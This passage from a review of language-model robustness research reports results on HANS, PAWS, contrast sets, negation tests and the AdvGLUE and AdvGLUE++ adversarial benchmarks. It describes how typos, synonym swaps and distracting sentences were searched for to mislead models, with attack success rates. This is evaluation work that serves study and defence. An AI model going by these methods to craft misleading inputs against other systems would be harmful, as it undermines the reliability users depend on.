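Their second test, PAWS, applies the same idea to paraphrases. The model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In ordinary collections such as QQP, a set of question pairs, shared words are a good sign of shared meaning. PAWS scrambles words to make that sign unreliable. For instance, "How do I get from Rome to Paris?" and "How do I get from Paris to Rome?" use the same words but ask different things. For this test, the 16 examples came from QQP.

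| Model | MNLI | HANS | Gap (points) | QQP | PAWS | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 14.8 | 91.3% | 40.1% | 51.2 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 12.0 | 89.0% | 39.5% | 49.5 |
| code-davinci-002, prompted | 77.6% | 75.3% | 2.3 | 83.5% | 73.7% | 9.8 |

The prompted model has by far the smallest gap between MNLI and HANS, but this is because it did worse on MNLI. It did no better than RoBERTa on HANS. On PAWS, it improved on the hard test by 34 points, while the fine-tuned models did worse than chance.

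A breakdown of the HANS score suggests why the two tests disagree. Si and colleagues report that code-davinci-002 rejected 96.9% of the false hypotheses in the lexical overlap items, but only 53.7% in the subsequence items and 42.2% in the constituent items. Averaged over both labels, its scores were 92%, 69% and 65%, respectively. PAWS is about word order, so it most resembles the lexical overlap items. The model did poorly on the other two types of HANS items, in which the words stay in their original order. Si and colleagues do not make this comparison. They leave open why the gaps appear for some shortcuts and not for others, though they suspect that the cause lies in pretraining.

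The scoring also narrows the differences on HANS, because a model that always follows the shortcut still gets 50%. The fine-tuned models scored about 40% on PAWS, which suggests that relying on shared words lowers accuracy more there and leaves more room for a better model to score higher.

Size alone does not explain the improvement on PAWS. Si and colleagues also tested text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, which scored 72.4% on QQP but only 42.4% on PAWS, hardly better than BERT. A version with 6.7 billion weights scored 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS. It had not learned the task, so its 8-point gap, though smaller than code-davinci-002's, is not evidence that it relied less on word overlap.

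The number of examples also mattered. With four QQP examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 78.2% on QQP and 80.5% on PAWS. With 16, it scored 5.3 points higher on QQP and 6.8 points lower on PAWS. Shared words usually signal shared meaning in QQP, so the longer prompt may have taught the model to rely on them, which would be consistent with Smith and colleagues' results. But this is only one comparison of two prompts, and Si and colleagues emphasise that the model remained robust with both.

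### Ten models, scored by label

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, took the near tie between RoBERTa and GPT-3 on HANS as a sign that scale might not be enough. They tested a wider range of models on 600 HANS items, 100 for each combination of shortcut and label. The prompt contained eight solved examples from MNLI. It gave the premise, then asked "Is it definitely true that", followed by the hypothesis.

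Six of the ten models came from OpenAI: text-davinci-001, code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are further-trained relatives of code-davinci-002, the first tuned on instructions and the second trained with RLHF. Google's PaLM has 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM is the same model after instruction tuning. Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion weights. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, and Mueller and colleagues used its instruction-tuned form with 34 billion weights.

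The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each label, first when the model answers directly and then when it writes an explanation before answering. The averages are calculated from the two label scores, since the labels are equally common.

| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Average | Entailment, explained | Non-entailment, explained | Average, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
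| text-davinci-001 | 56 | 82 | 69 | 99 | 2 | 50.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 81 | 86.5 | 97 | 59 | 78 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 91 | 81.5 | 97 | 57 | 77 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 70 | 83.5 | 100 | 48 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 39 | 60.5 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 80.5 | 97 | 58 | 77.5 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 79 | 99 | 55 | 77 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 69.5 | 100 | 46 | 73 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 81 | 98 | 51 | 74.5 |
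| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 79 | 68 | 79 | 73.5 |

When they answered directly, text-davinci-001 and Flan-PaLM both got about 69% right, but they made different errors. Text-davinci-001 scored 56% on entailment and 82% on non-entailment, so it rejected nearly half of the valid hypotheses. Flan-PaLM scored 100% and 39%, so it accepted every valid hypothesis and most of the invalid ones. Only Flan-PaLM's results are what we would expect from a model using the shortcuts. Text-davinci-001 probably did well on non-entailment more because it tended to answer "no" than because it understood the grammar.

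Like Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 was biased toward answering "entailment", but less so. It got 97% of the entailment items and 64% of the non-entailment items right. Its average of 80.5% is higher than the 76% that online workers scored in McCoy and colleagues' study. However, the workers' errors were spread evenly over the two labels, while nearly all of GPT-4's came from accepting hypotheses that did not follow from the premise.

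Code-davinci-002 had the highest average, though it was neither the newest model nor one of the largest. Llama 2 did slightly better than PaLM with about an eighth as many weights. Further training had inconsistent effects. Instruction tuning cut PaLM's non-entailment score from 60% to 39%, whereas text-davinci-002, a further-trained version of code-davinci-002, scored 10 points higher than its predecessor on non-entailment and 20 points lower on entailment.

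These rankings are unreliable, however, because the same model can score very differently when another team tests it. Code-davinci-002 averaged 86.5% here and 75.3% in the test by Si and colleagues, though both teams used examples from MNLI. With 600 items, random error is only about 1.4 points, so most of the 11-point difference must come from the wording of the prompt, the number and choice of solved examples, or other details of the setup. Differences of a few points between models in the table are therefore weak evidence of which is more robust.

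The results are more consistent when broken down by shortcut. The next table gives accuracy on non-entailment items for each shortcut, from all four experiments, with overall accuracy on entailment items for comparison. All the models answered directly. The Megatron-Turing figures are averages of its scores across templates.

| Model and setting | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Entailment items |
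|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% | 97% |
| Megatron-Turing, 32 examples, corrected for bias | 98% | 61% | 70% | 75% |
| code-davinci-002, 16 examples | 97% | 54% | 42% | 86% |
| code-davinci-002, 8 examples | 99% | 70% | 74% | 92% |
| text-davinci-001, 8 examples | 86% | 76% | 85% | 56% |
| Llama 2, 8 examples | 99% | 78% | 27% | 94% |
| Flan-PaLM, 8 examples | 78% | 36% | 3% | 100% |
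| GPT-4, 8 examples | 94% | 48% | 49% | 97% |

Every prompted model was far better than BERT at rejecting a hypothesis that only rearranged the words of the premise. Most did much worse when the hypothesis was an exact copy of part of the premise. Flan-PaLM accepted almost every clause copied from a premise, even one that followed "if" or "probably". This may be partly because a copied phrase looks more like the premise than a rearranged one does. Smith and colleagues explained Megatron-Turing's results that way, and noted that the model was also better at accepting a valid hypothesis when the wording matched exactly.

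### Turning statements into questions, and past into present

Mueller and colleagues also tested grammar outside NLI, with two tasks that separate a grammatical rule from a rule based on word position. In the first, the model turns a statement into a yes/no question. For "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", it should move "have" to the front. The eight solved examples are consistent with moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first one in the sentence, but the two rules give different answers on the test sentences. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", moving the main auxiliary gives "Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?" A model that follows word position would move "have" instead.

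In the second task, the model changes a sentence from the past to the present tense. "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras" should become "The yak upon my ravens entertains her zebras", because the verb agrees with its subject, "yak". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun writes "entertain", because "ravens" is plural. As in the first task, the solved examples fit both rules, since the nouns in each example were either all singular or all plural. For each task, Mueller and colleagues used 100 test sentences where the two rules give the same answer and 100 where they give different answers.

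All the models except text-davinci-001 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on the ambiguous sentences, which shows that they had understood the tasks. Their results on the revealing sentences varied widely, and size did not account for the differences. Code-davinci-002 beat all the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. CodeLlama has half as many weights as Llama 2 but did significantly better at forming questions and about equally well on tense. Mueller and colleagues attributed the advantage to code in the training data, which they estimated at 20% for code-davinci-002 and CodeLlama and about 4 or 5% for Llama 2 and PaLM. Code is full of nested structures, and a model may need to keep track of distant elements to predict it, so learning from code might help with nested sentences.

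The evidence that training on code helps is only suggestive. Some of the figures for code are estimates because OpenAI does not publish them. CodeLlama also differs from Llama 2 in its instruction tuning and amount of training text, so code alone may not explain its lead. On HANS, Mueller and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models trained on code.

The errors in question formation did not follow the expected shortcut either. Models mostly moved whichever auxiliary was affirmative, regardless of its position. For example, they turned "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" into a question beginning "Has the unicorn". The prompt did not encourage this, since half of the verbs in the solved examples were negative. Mueller and colleagues suspected that models prefer the form that is more common in ordinary text, particularly at the start of a question.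 If so, the shortcut came from pretraining, and choosing different examples for the prompt would not have removed it.

### Why explanations lowered the scores

Chain-of-thought prompting mostly made performance on HANS worse, lowering accuracy on non-entailment items for eight of the ten models. GPT-4 fell from 64% to 58%, which could be partly chance, since each score has a random error of nearly 3 points. Five other models fell by more than 20 points. Text-davinci-001 fell from 82% to 2% and rose to 99% on entailment, so it had switched from answering "no" too often to answering "yes" almost every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored under 10% on both labels. A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" would have produced a high score on one of them, so its outputs probably no longer contained a usable answer.

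The explanations that Mueller and colleagues wrote for the eight solved examples were short grammatical analyses, and the model had to produce a similar one before answering. In one of theirs, they noted that "regulations" played the same role in both sentences, as did "emissions" and "reduce", and ended with "Yes". Comparing the sentences word by word may encourage a model to treat overlap as evidence.

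They also print a sample output for the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis "The lawyer advised the actor". The analysis correctly labels the lawyer as the subject of the premise, wrongly labels the actor as the subject of the hypothesis, and ends with "Yes". It doesn't mention who gave the advice, which determines the correct answer.

Explanations had mixed effects in the grammar tasks too. In question formation, they tended to raise accuracy on the ambiguous sentences without improving it on the revealing ones. For changing tense, verbal explanations lowered both scores, and explanations written as program code lowered only the score on the revealing sentences. A developer who tuned a prompt on ordinary test items could therefore choose a chain of thought that made the model rely more on shortcuts and see only a better score. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge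 that better prompts might give better results, and cite Drozdov and colleagues (2023), who got more robust generalisation from a series of chain-of-thought prompts.

Mueller and colleagues could also check the reasoning in the code-style explanations, because each step stored a piece of the sentence, such as its main subject, under a name. Models that identified these pieces correctly also tended to answer the revealing sentences correctly (rank correlation 0.71) and to give answers that matched their own analysis (correlation 0.87). When the researchers replaced the names with invented words such as "wug" and "dax", code-davinci-002 fell from 97% to 76%, but GPT-4 fell only from 97% to 96%. GPT-4 stayed at 97% even when the names were deliberately misleading, such as a variable called "main object" that held the verb phrase.

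GPT-4 was thus much less sensitive to superficial changes in an explanation than an earlier model, even though its HANS score was lower. The link between accurate analysis and correct answers is also a reason to expect reasoning models to do better, because they learn to work through a problem at length instead of imitating eight short analyses in a prompt. The ten models Mueller and colleagues tested predate that kind of training, so the drop they found with explanations is weak evidence about how a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 would do on HANS.

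## Do they stay correct when a small edit changes the answer?

Contrast sets are closer to ordinary test questions than HANS items, which come from templates and so resemble one another. Few results exist for prompted models on contrast sets, and most are poor. One of OpenAI's 2022 models answered only about one question in six correctly on every version of the passage. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still gave its original answer about half the time when a question it had answered correctly was changed to ask for any other answer.

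### Ten datasets edited by experts

Gardner and colleagues asked researchers who knew each dataset well, mostly the people who had built it, to edit a sample of its test items. An edit usually took one to three minutes. In one passage, the secret agent Matt Helm has to stop Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question is who has the gadgets, and the answer is Helm. In the edited passage, Helm has to stop Tung-Tze even though "he" is armed with the gadgets, so the answer becomes Tung-Tze.

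The edits targeted what each dataset was built to test. DROP, for example, tests counting, sorting and arithmetic using information in a paragraph. Its editors added a reasoning step to a question, changed "shortest" to "longest", or swapped the order of two events. The team tested a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time, using both the original test and the edited items. Consistency is scored on each original item together with its edits.

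| Dataset | Task | Model | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP | Arithmetic and sorting over a passage | MTMSN, built on BERT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase such as "with forks" belong to? | A parser using ELMo, a language model older than BERT | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

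(The accuracy figures for DROP are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers.)

The edited items might be harder than the originals. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions on each of four datasets, and nobody answered items they had edited. On IMDb, people scored 0.4 points lower on the edited items, while BERT scored 9.6 points lower. On Quoref, the dataset with the spy gadgets, people scored 6.8 points lower and the model 15.1. Added difficulty may therefore explain a good part of the model's drop on Quoref, but almost none of it on IMDb.

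### Reading consistency against accuracy

A model that is often wrong will also have low consistency, whatever the pattern of its errors. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows which consistency scores are possible at a given accuracy.

Consistency is the share of pairs, each made of an original item and one edit, in which a model answers both items correctly. A model with 80% accuracy on 100 pairs makes 40 errors on the 200 items. If each error falls in a different pair, its consistency is 60%. If the errors fall in 20 pairs, two to a pair, its consistency is 80%. If errors are independent, it is about 64% (0.8 × 0.8). In general, a model with accuracy p on pairs has a consistency between 2p − 1 (or zero, if p is below one half) and p, and about p² if its errors are independent.

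Relative consistency places a model's score within this range. Suppose there are n pairs and the model gets a of the 2n items right. Johnson and Marasović count every way in which those a right answers could fall among the items, and find the share of these arrangements that have exactly c complete pairs:

share with c complete pairs = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) ÷ C(2n, a)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first factor counts the ways to choose the complete pairs, and the second counts the ways to choose the pairs with one right answer. The power of two counts the ways to choose which answer is right in each of those one-right pairs. Relative consistency is the sum of these shares up to the model's number of complete pairs.

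With 5 pairs and 8 right answers there are 45 arrangements. The model completes 3 pairs in 40 of these and 4 pairs in the other 5. A model that completes 3 therefore has a relative consistency of 40/45, or 89%, and one that completes 4 has 100%. The measure is more informative on larger sets, where possible consistency scores cluster near the square of the accuracy. On 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while one with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has 37.1%. The second is the better model to use, but its right answers form complete pairs slightly less often than expected by chance.

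Relative consistency separates two models that had looked alike in the 2020 results. The parser had a consistency of 17.3%, and a RoBERTa model on ROPES, a reading test, had 17.6%. But the parser was right on 55.3% of items overall, so its consistency would have been about 31% if its errors were independent, and its relative consistency is close to zero. RoBERTa was right on only 40.1%, and its relative consistency is 97.8%. In "demanded talks with", the parser seems to have a fixed preference for attaching "with" to one of the two words, whatever follows, so it gets one item of the pair right and the other wrong.

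The formula treats all items as equally difficult, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. In practice some passages are harder than others, so correct answers cluster in the easier pairs and raise consistency, even if the model mostly ignores the edits. A low relative consistency is therefore stronger evidence of brittleness than a high one is of robustness.

### Negation in reading passages

Later work has often used edits that add, move or remove a negation. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović built one of the larger tests of this kind, *CONDAQA* (2022), which has 14,182 question–answer pairs about Wikipedia passages. Online workers edited each passage in three ways, by paraphrasing the negation, changing its scope (what it applies to), and removing it. For example, a passage might say that a town did not repair its bridge after a flood, with a question about whether lorries could cross it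 a year later. The answer stays the same if the edited passage says the town "left the bridge unrepaired", but reverses if it says the town repaired the bridge and not the road.

According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), consistency across an original passage and all its edits is arguably more important than accuracy, because understanding a negation includes knowing what follows when it moves or disappears. People reached 81% consistency in 2022, while the best model, UnifiedQA-v2 with 3 billion weights, reached 42%.

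Johnson and Marasović fine-tuned that model and a smaller version, with 770 million weights, on the CondaQA training questions. The table gives their results for pairs of an original passage and one edited version of it, with p² added for comparison.

| Model | Edit | Accuracy | Consistency | If errors were independent | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million weights | Scope changed | 66.8% | 42.9% | 44.7% | 17.1% |
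| 770 million weights | Negation removed | 67.1% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 10.1% |
| 3 billion weights | Scope changed | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.1% | 80.8% |
| 3 billion weights | Negation removed | 76.8% | 60.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% |

The larger model was more accurate, and it also got both answers in a pair right more often than expected from its accuracy alone (p²). The smaller model did so less often than expected from its own accuracy. These differences are only one to three points, though, and two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for an effect of scale.

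*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with models given only a prompt with no solved examples. Its figures for BERT, RoBERTa, UnifiedQA and OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 come from the original CondaQA study. The last two columns give consistency on pairs.

| Model | Use | Accuracy | Consistency, whole group | Paraphrase pairs | Scope pairs |
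|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Fine-tuned | 46.3% | 2.2% | 44.2% | 14.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 54.1% | 13.6% | 51.6% | 26.5% |
| UnifiedQA-v2, 770 million weights | Fine-tuned | 66.7% | 30.2% | 64.0% | 43.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | Prompted | 54.0% | 16.3% | 55.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Prompted | 48.6% | 2.1% | 52.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Prompted | 58.9% | 14.8% | 62.5% | 30.1% |

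Without any training on CondaQA, text-davinci-002 did about as well as RoBERTa. The larger Llama model was nearly five points more accurate than text-davinci-002 but slightly less consistent, so ranking the two by accuracy would give the wrong order for consistency.

All six models did much better on paraphrases than on changes of scope. A model can pass a paraphrase pair by repeating a correct answer, but this fails when the edit reverses the answer. On scope pairs, text-davinci-002 scored almost exactly what it would if its errors within a pair were independent (54% × 54% is 29%). The other five scored below the level expected from independent errors, as models would if they often kept their old answer after the edit. The comparison is approximate because it uses overall accuracy in place of accuracy on the scope pairs.

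Tan and Blanco also tried to teach the models negation by training them further to predict, from one Wikipedia sentence, whether the next would contain a negation. The best version, which used words such as "unable", raised RoBERTa's accuracy on CondaQA from 54.1% to 68.0% and its consistency from 12.7% to 33.4%. The same training added less than a percentage point to either score for the larger Llama model. But after the negation training, RoBERTa was also trained on CondaQA's own training questions, while Llama was only given a prompt, so the result doesn't show that the Llama model was unable to learn.

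Models do worse than guessing on some negation tests. BERT fine-tuned on SNLI scored 6.0% on NMoNLI, a set of negated inference questions, and over 99% after Tan and Blanco fine-tuned it on NMoNLI's training data. NeQA consists of multiple-choice questions with a negation and two possible answers. The 1-billion-weight Llama scored 38% on it and the 3-billion-weight one scored 63%, while text-davinci-003 scored 71% in an earlier study. A score well below 50% suggests that a model is ignoring the "not".

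### "What is not the capital of India?"

Few published experiments report both accuracy and consistency on contrast sets for the large models of 2025 and 2026. The Llama models that Tan and Blanco tested in 2026 had at most 3 billion weights. The closest evidence for larger recent models comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), in which Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked each model every question twice, once unchanged and once with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" added. For example, any answer except New Delhi is correct for "What is not the capital of India?" The questions came from six collections, two of them about images.

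Yoon and colleagues took the questions that a model first answered correctly and measured how often it changed its answer after the negation. A changed answer is the right outcome here, unlike with the attack success rate. The last column shows the change rate multiplied by the original accuracy, which is only a rough consistency score because both figures are averages over collections of different difficulty.

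| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Changed a correct answer when negated | Approximate consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 33% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 44.8% | 62.6% | 28% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 41.9% | 47.4% | 20% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 32.6% | 39.1% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 47.2% | 52.9% | 25% |
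| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (text only) | 39.3% | 28.9% | 11% |

Google's Gemma models improved with size, but GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answers less often than the largest Gemma, even though it had learned more of the answers. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always the right type, such as another city, so the models had usually identified the type of answer required.

These rates do not directly predict how often models fail on ordinary text. People seldom ask what is not the capital of a country, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer as if it weren't there. However, the measure is also lenient, because it counts any changed answer as a success. If a person has two occupations, a model can pass by naming the second after the negation, even though that answer is wrong.

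The models repeated their answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues found this surprising, since knowing the capital well should make it easier to avoid. Their explanation is that, in Gemma 3, the negation weakens attention heads (the parts that carry information from one word's position to another) that fetch the original answer, and strengthens support for other answers of the same kind. The model does not use the original answer to work out what to exclude. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it despite the weakening.

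To test this, they removed the average shift that a negation produces in the network's internal state. Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights then gave the original answer in 41.8% of cases, up from 4.6%. The rate hardly changed in Llama 3.1 (19.6% to 19.7%) and rose only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5. The explanation is therefore well supported for Gemma and much less so for the others.

### Contrast sets written by language models

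Expert editing takes about a week per thousand items, and several teams have tried using language models for it instead. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) gave seven models test items with their correct labels. They told each model to act as a "robustness checker" and make minimal changes that produced a harder item with the same label. They asked for the same label because they had no people to check whether an edit had changed it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the resulting sets contrast sets, but in the terms used here they are perturbations.

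After fine-tuning on each task, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 93.4% on the original IMDb items and 86.3% on the original SNLI items.

| Who wrote the edits | IMDb accuracy | IMDb consistency | SNLI accuracy | SNLI consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8% | 85.2% | 57.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 | 92.7% | 91.0% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 93.2% | 80.6% | 75.2% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 84.8% | 82.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
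| Gardner and colleagues' experts | 84.8% | 81.6% | – | – |

The same classifier scored between 48.6% and 80.6% on edited SNLI items, depending on which model had written them. GPT-4o's edited film reviews were easier for the classifier than the originals, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspected that they were too easy to be useful. The low scores are also hard to interpret. Llama 2 rewrote the text far more heavily than GPT-3.5 did, and a heavy rewrite can change the correct label without anyone noticing. Someone would have to read the items to tell whether they are difficult or mislabeled.

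The same problem affected an experiment with edits meant to change the label. DistilBERT's answer changed in 56% of cases when GPT-3.5 edited SNLI pairs using a single direct prompt, and in 79% when GPT-4o did. In the remaining cases, the edit may have failed to change the label, or DistilBERT may have missed the change. The problem is more striking in *WSC+* (2024), where GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 36.1% of the questions it had written itself. It did better on those written by GPT-4, which may simply have been clearer.

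Yoon and colleagues avoided some of this by using fixed grammatical rules to insert the negation and a model only as a filter. The filter, GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected 17% of the edited questions, mostly because "never" added a meaning about time. Three of the researchers also checked a sample of 240. All three agreed on whether the negation applied to the whole question for 77% of the sample, and the filter matched the majority for 85%. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own. Its verdicts matched people's 96% of the time, but the researchers checked this only on answers from Gemma 3.

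A test set with unchecked labels can still point to a weakness worth investigating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using model-written items to find roughly where a classifier fails, then having people write test items for that weakness.

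## Do typos, synonyms and distracting text still mislead them?

Perturbation tests use edits that should leave the answer unchanged, such as typos, synonyms or stray sentences. On AdvGLUE, the best-known test of this kind, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 lost 9 to 10 points, while the best model on the test's public leaderboard lost 27. GPT-4 did better partly because the test was old. When researchers searched for edits that misled newer models, GPT-4 lost 24 to 32 points. Reasoning models were still affected in 2026, when keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by up to 15 points and misleading passages cut the average scores of seven reasoning models by at least 30%.

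### How Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues started from questions in five GLUE tasks. SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. The other three are the QQP question pairs and the inference tests MNLI and RTE. The 14 methods make three kinds of edit:

- Word level (five methods): misspelling a word, replacing it with a near-synonym or another word that fits the context, or mixing these changes.
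- Sentence level (five methods): rephrasing or restructuring a sentence, or adding something irrelevant, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true".
- Human-written (four methods): questions from earlier tests, including ANLI, that involve negation, numbers, the order of events or a decoy sentence.

Programs searched for word changes and restructured sentences that made one of three models answer wrongly. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa networks, all fine-tuned on GLUE. Wang and colleagues kept an edit only if the other two models also answered wrongly. They rejected word changes that affected more than 15% of the words, and kept the restructured sentences closest in meaning to the originals.

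Five online workers then labeled each surviving item. An item entered the test only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original one. To qualify, a worker had to answer at least 17 of 20 ordinary GLUE questions correctly.

About 90% of the edits failed somewhere in this process. Between 60% and 80% failed the automatic checks, mostly because they didn't fool all three models or changed too many words. Of those that passed, 30 to 40% were rejected because the workers disagreed with one another and 20 to 30% because the label had changed. So more than half of the edits that fooled all three models were unclear or wrong to human readers. The paper's abstract attributes the 90% failure rate to edits that changed the meaning or misled people too, but most of the failures came at the automatic checks. On MNLI, the workers' agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect)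 was 0.33 before the filtering and 0.67 after it.

Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85 to 92% on the filtered items, depending on the task. They measured it by comparing one randomly chosen worker's answers with the majority label. Since at least four of five workers had to agree on every item, the figure could hardly fall much below 80%, so it is a poor measure of how hard people found the questions.

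The finished test has 4,978 items. The irrelevant additions and human-written questions, 1,760 in all, skipped the filter because Wang and colleagues considered their labels safe. The other 3,218 are in the test because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa.

Fine-tuned models of the time did badly on this test. BERT-Large fell from 85.8 on GLUE to 33.7 on AdvGLUE, RoBERTa-Large from 91.4 to 50.2, and DeBERTa, the best of them, from 92.7 to 60.9. This order is consistent with a test aimed at BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits also misled ELECTRA, which was not a target and scored lower than RoBERTa.

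### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE

*DecodingTrust* tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without giving them solved examples. It tried three prompts on each model: a basic one, one that described the task more fully, and one that warned that someone might have added typos, bad grammar or synonyms to the text. The table compares the two models with the best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time. The gaps and drops are calculated from the two accuracies.

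| Model | Prompt | Unaltered text | AdvGLUE | Gap (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best leaderboard model | – | 92.7% | 65.8% | 26.9 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Basic | 79.1% | 67.4% | 11.8 | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | Fuller description | 74.2% | 63.2% | 11.0 | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | Warning | 78.5% | 64.1% | 14.4 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 87.6% | 78.2% | 9.4 | 11% |
| GPT-4 | Fuller description | 83.7% | 74.8% | 9.0 | 11% |
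| GPT-4 | Warning | 88.3% | 78.4% | 9.9 | 11% |

Both GPT models have much smaller gaps than the leaderboard model, but for different reasons. With its best prompt, GPT-4's gap is 17 points smaller. About 13 of those points come from a higher score on the altered text and about 4 from a lower score on the unaltered text. If GPT-4 had matched the leaderboard model's 92.7% on unaltered text and scored the same 78.4% on AdvGLUE, its gap would still have been only 14 points, about half the leaderboard model's.

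GPT-3.5 was hardly better than the leaderboard model on the altered text. The smallest gap between its scores on the unaltered and altered text was 11.0 points, but with that prompt it scored lower than the leaderboard model on both. With the basic prompt, its gap was 15 points smaller than the leaderboard model's, but it scored only 1.6 points higher on the altered text. The rest of the difference came from its lower score on the unaltered text.

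The unaltered scores may not be fully comparable either. *DecodingTrust* tested the GPT models on the original versions of the questions that AdvGLUE had altered, while the leaderboard model's 92.7% probably comes from the full GLUE test, as the unaltered scores in Wang and colleagues' paper do. The filter tended to keep questions where a small edit could change a model's answer, and these may be harder than average even before the edit. If so, part of GPT-4's four-point deficit is due to harder questions.

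The prompt that warned about altered text hardly helped GPT-4 and made GPT-3.5 slightly worse. With that prompt, 9.8% of GPT-3.5's responses to altered text were outside the permitted answers, up from 2.6% on unaltered text. The increase in invalid responses could account for up to half of its 14-point loss. GPT-3.5 often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, which a user might prefer to a confident wrong answer. GPT-4 seldom refused, but it sometimes called the tone of a review "neutral", which was not an option.

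Attack success rates in *DecodingTrust* also varied by kind of edit. For GPT-4, they were 31.6% for restructured sentences and irrelevant additions, 19.8% for word-level edits and 19.6% for human-written questions. For GPT-3.5, they were 42.3%, 27.5% and 40.8%. Typos were the weakest word-level edit, at 9.4% for GPT-4. The paper appears to define the rate as one minus accuracy, which would include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. GPT-4 answered about 12% of the unaltered questions wrongly with the basic prompt, so typos chosen to mislead BERT and RoBERTa do not seem to have reduced its accuracy.

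### Edits aimed at newer models

*DecodingTrust* introduced AdvGLUE++ to test whether the GPT models were robust or the older test had just become too easy for them. The paper used the same five tasks and five kinds of word-level edit, but searched for edits that misled three open, instruction-tuned chat models from 2023: Alpaca (7 billion weights), Vicuna and StableVicuna (13 billion each). It then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the altered text, using the basic prompt.

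| Models the edits were meant to mislead | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 gap (points) | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 67.4% | 11.8 | 78.2% | 9.4 |
| Alpaca | 49.2% | 29.9 | 55.6% | 32.0 |
| Vicuna | 50.4% | 28.7 | 59.0% | 28.6 |
| StableVicuna | 59.7% | 19.4 | 63.3% | 24.3 |

GPT-4's gap roughly tripled, to about the size of the leaderboard model's gap on AdvGLUE. Its lead over GPT-3.5 shrank from 11 points to between 4 and 9. On the Alpaca and StableVicuna sets, GPT-4's gap was larger than GPT-3.5's because GPT-4 started from a higher score.

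A fixed adversarial set overstates the robustness of later models. Wang and colleagues chose most AdvGLUE items because BERT and RoBERTa failed on them. An edit that exploits a quirk of those networks need not work on a network trained differently, so a new model gains points just by failing on different inputs. The same thing happened within ANLI, where RoBERTa solved almost half of the questions that had fooled BERT. Leaked test items are a less likely explanation for GPT-4's score, since Wang and colleagues kept the AdvGLUE test set private.

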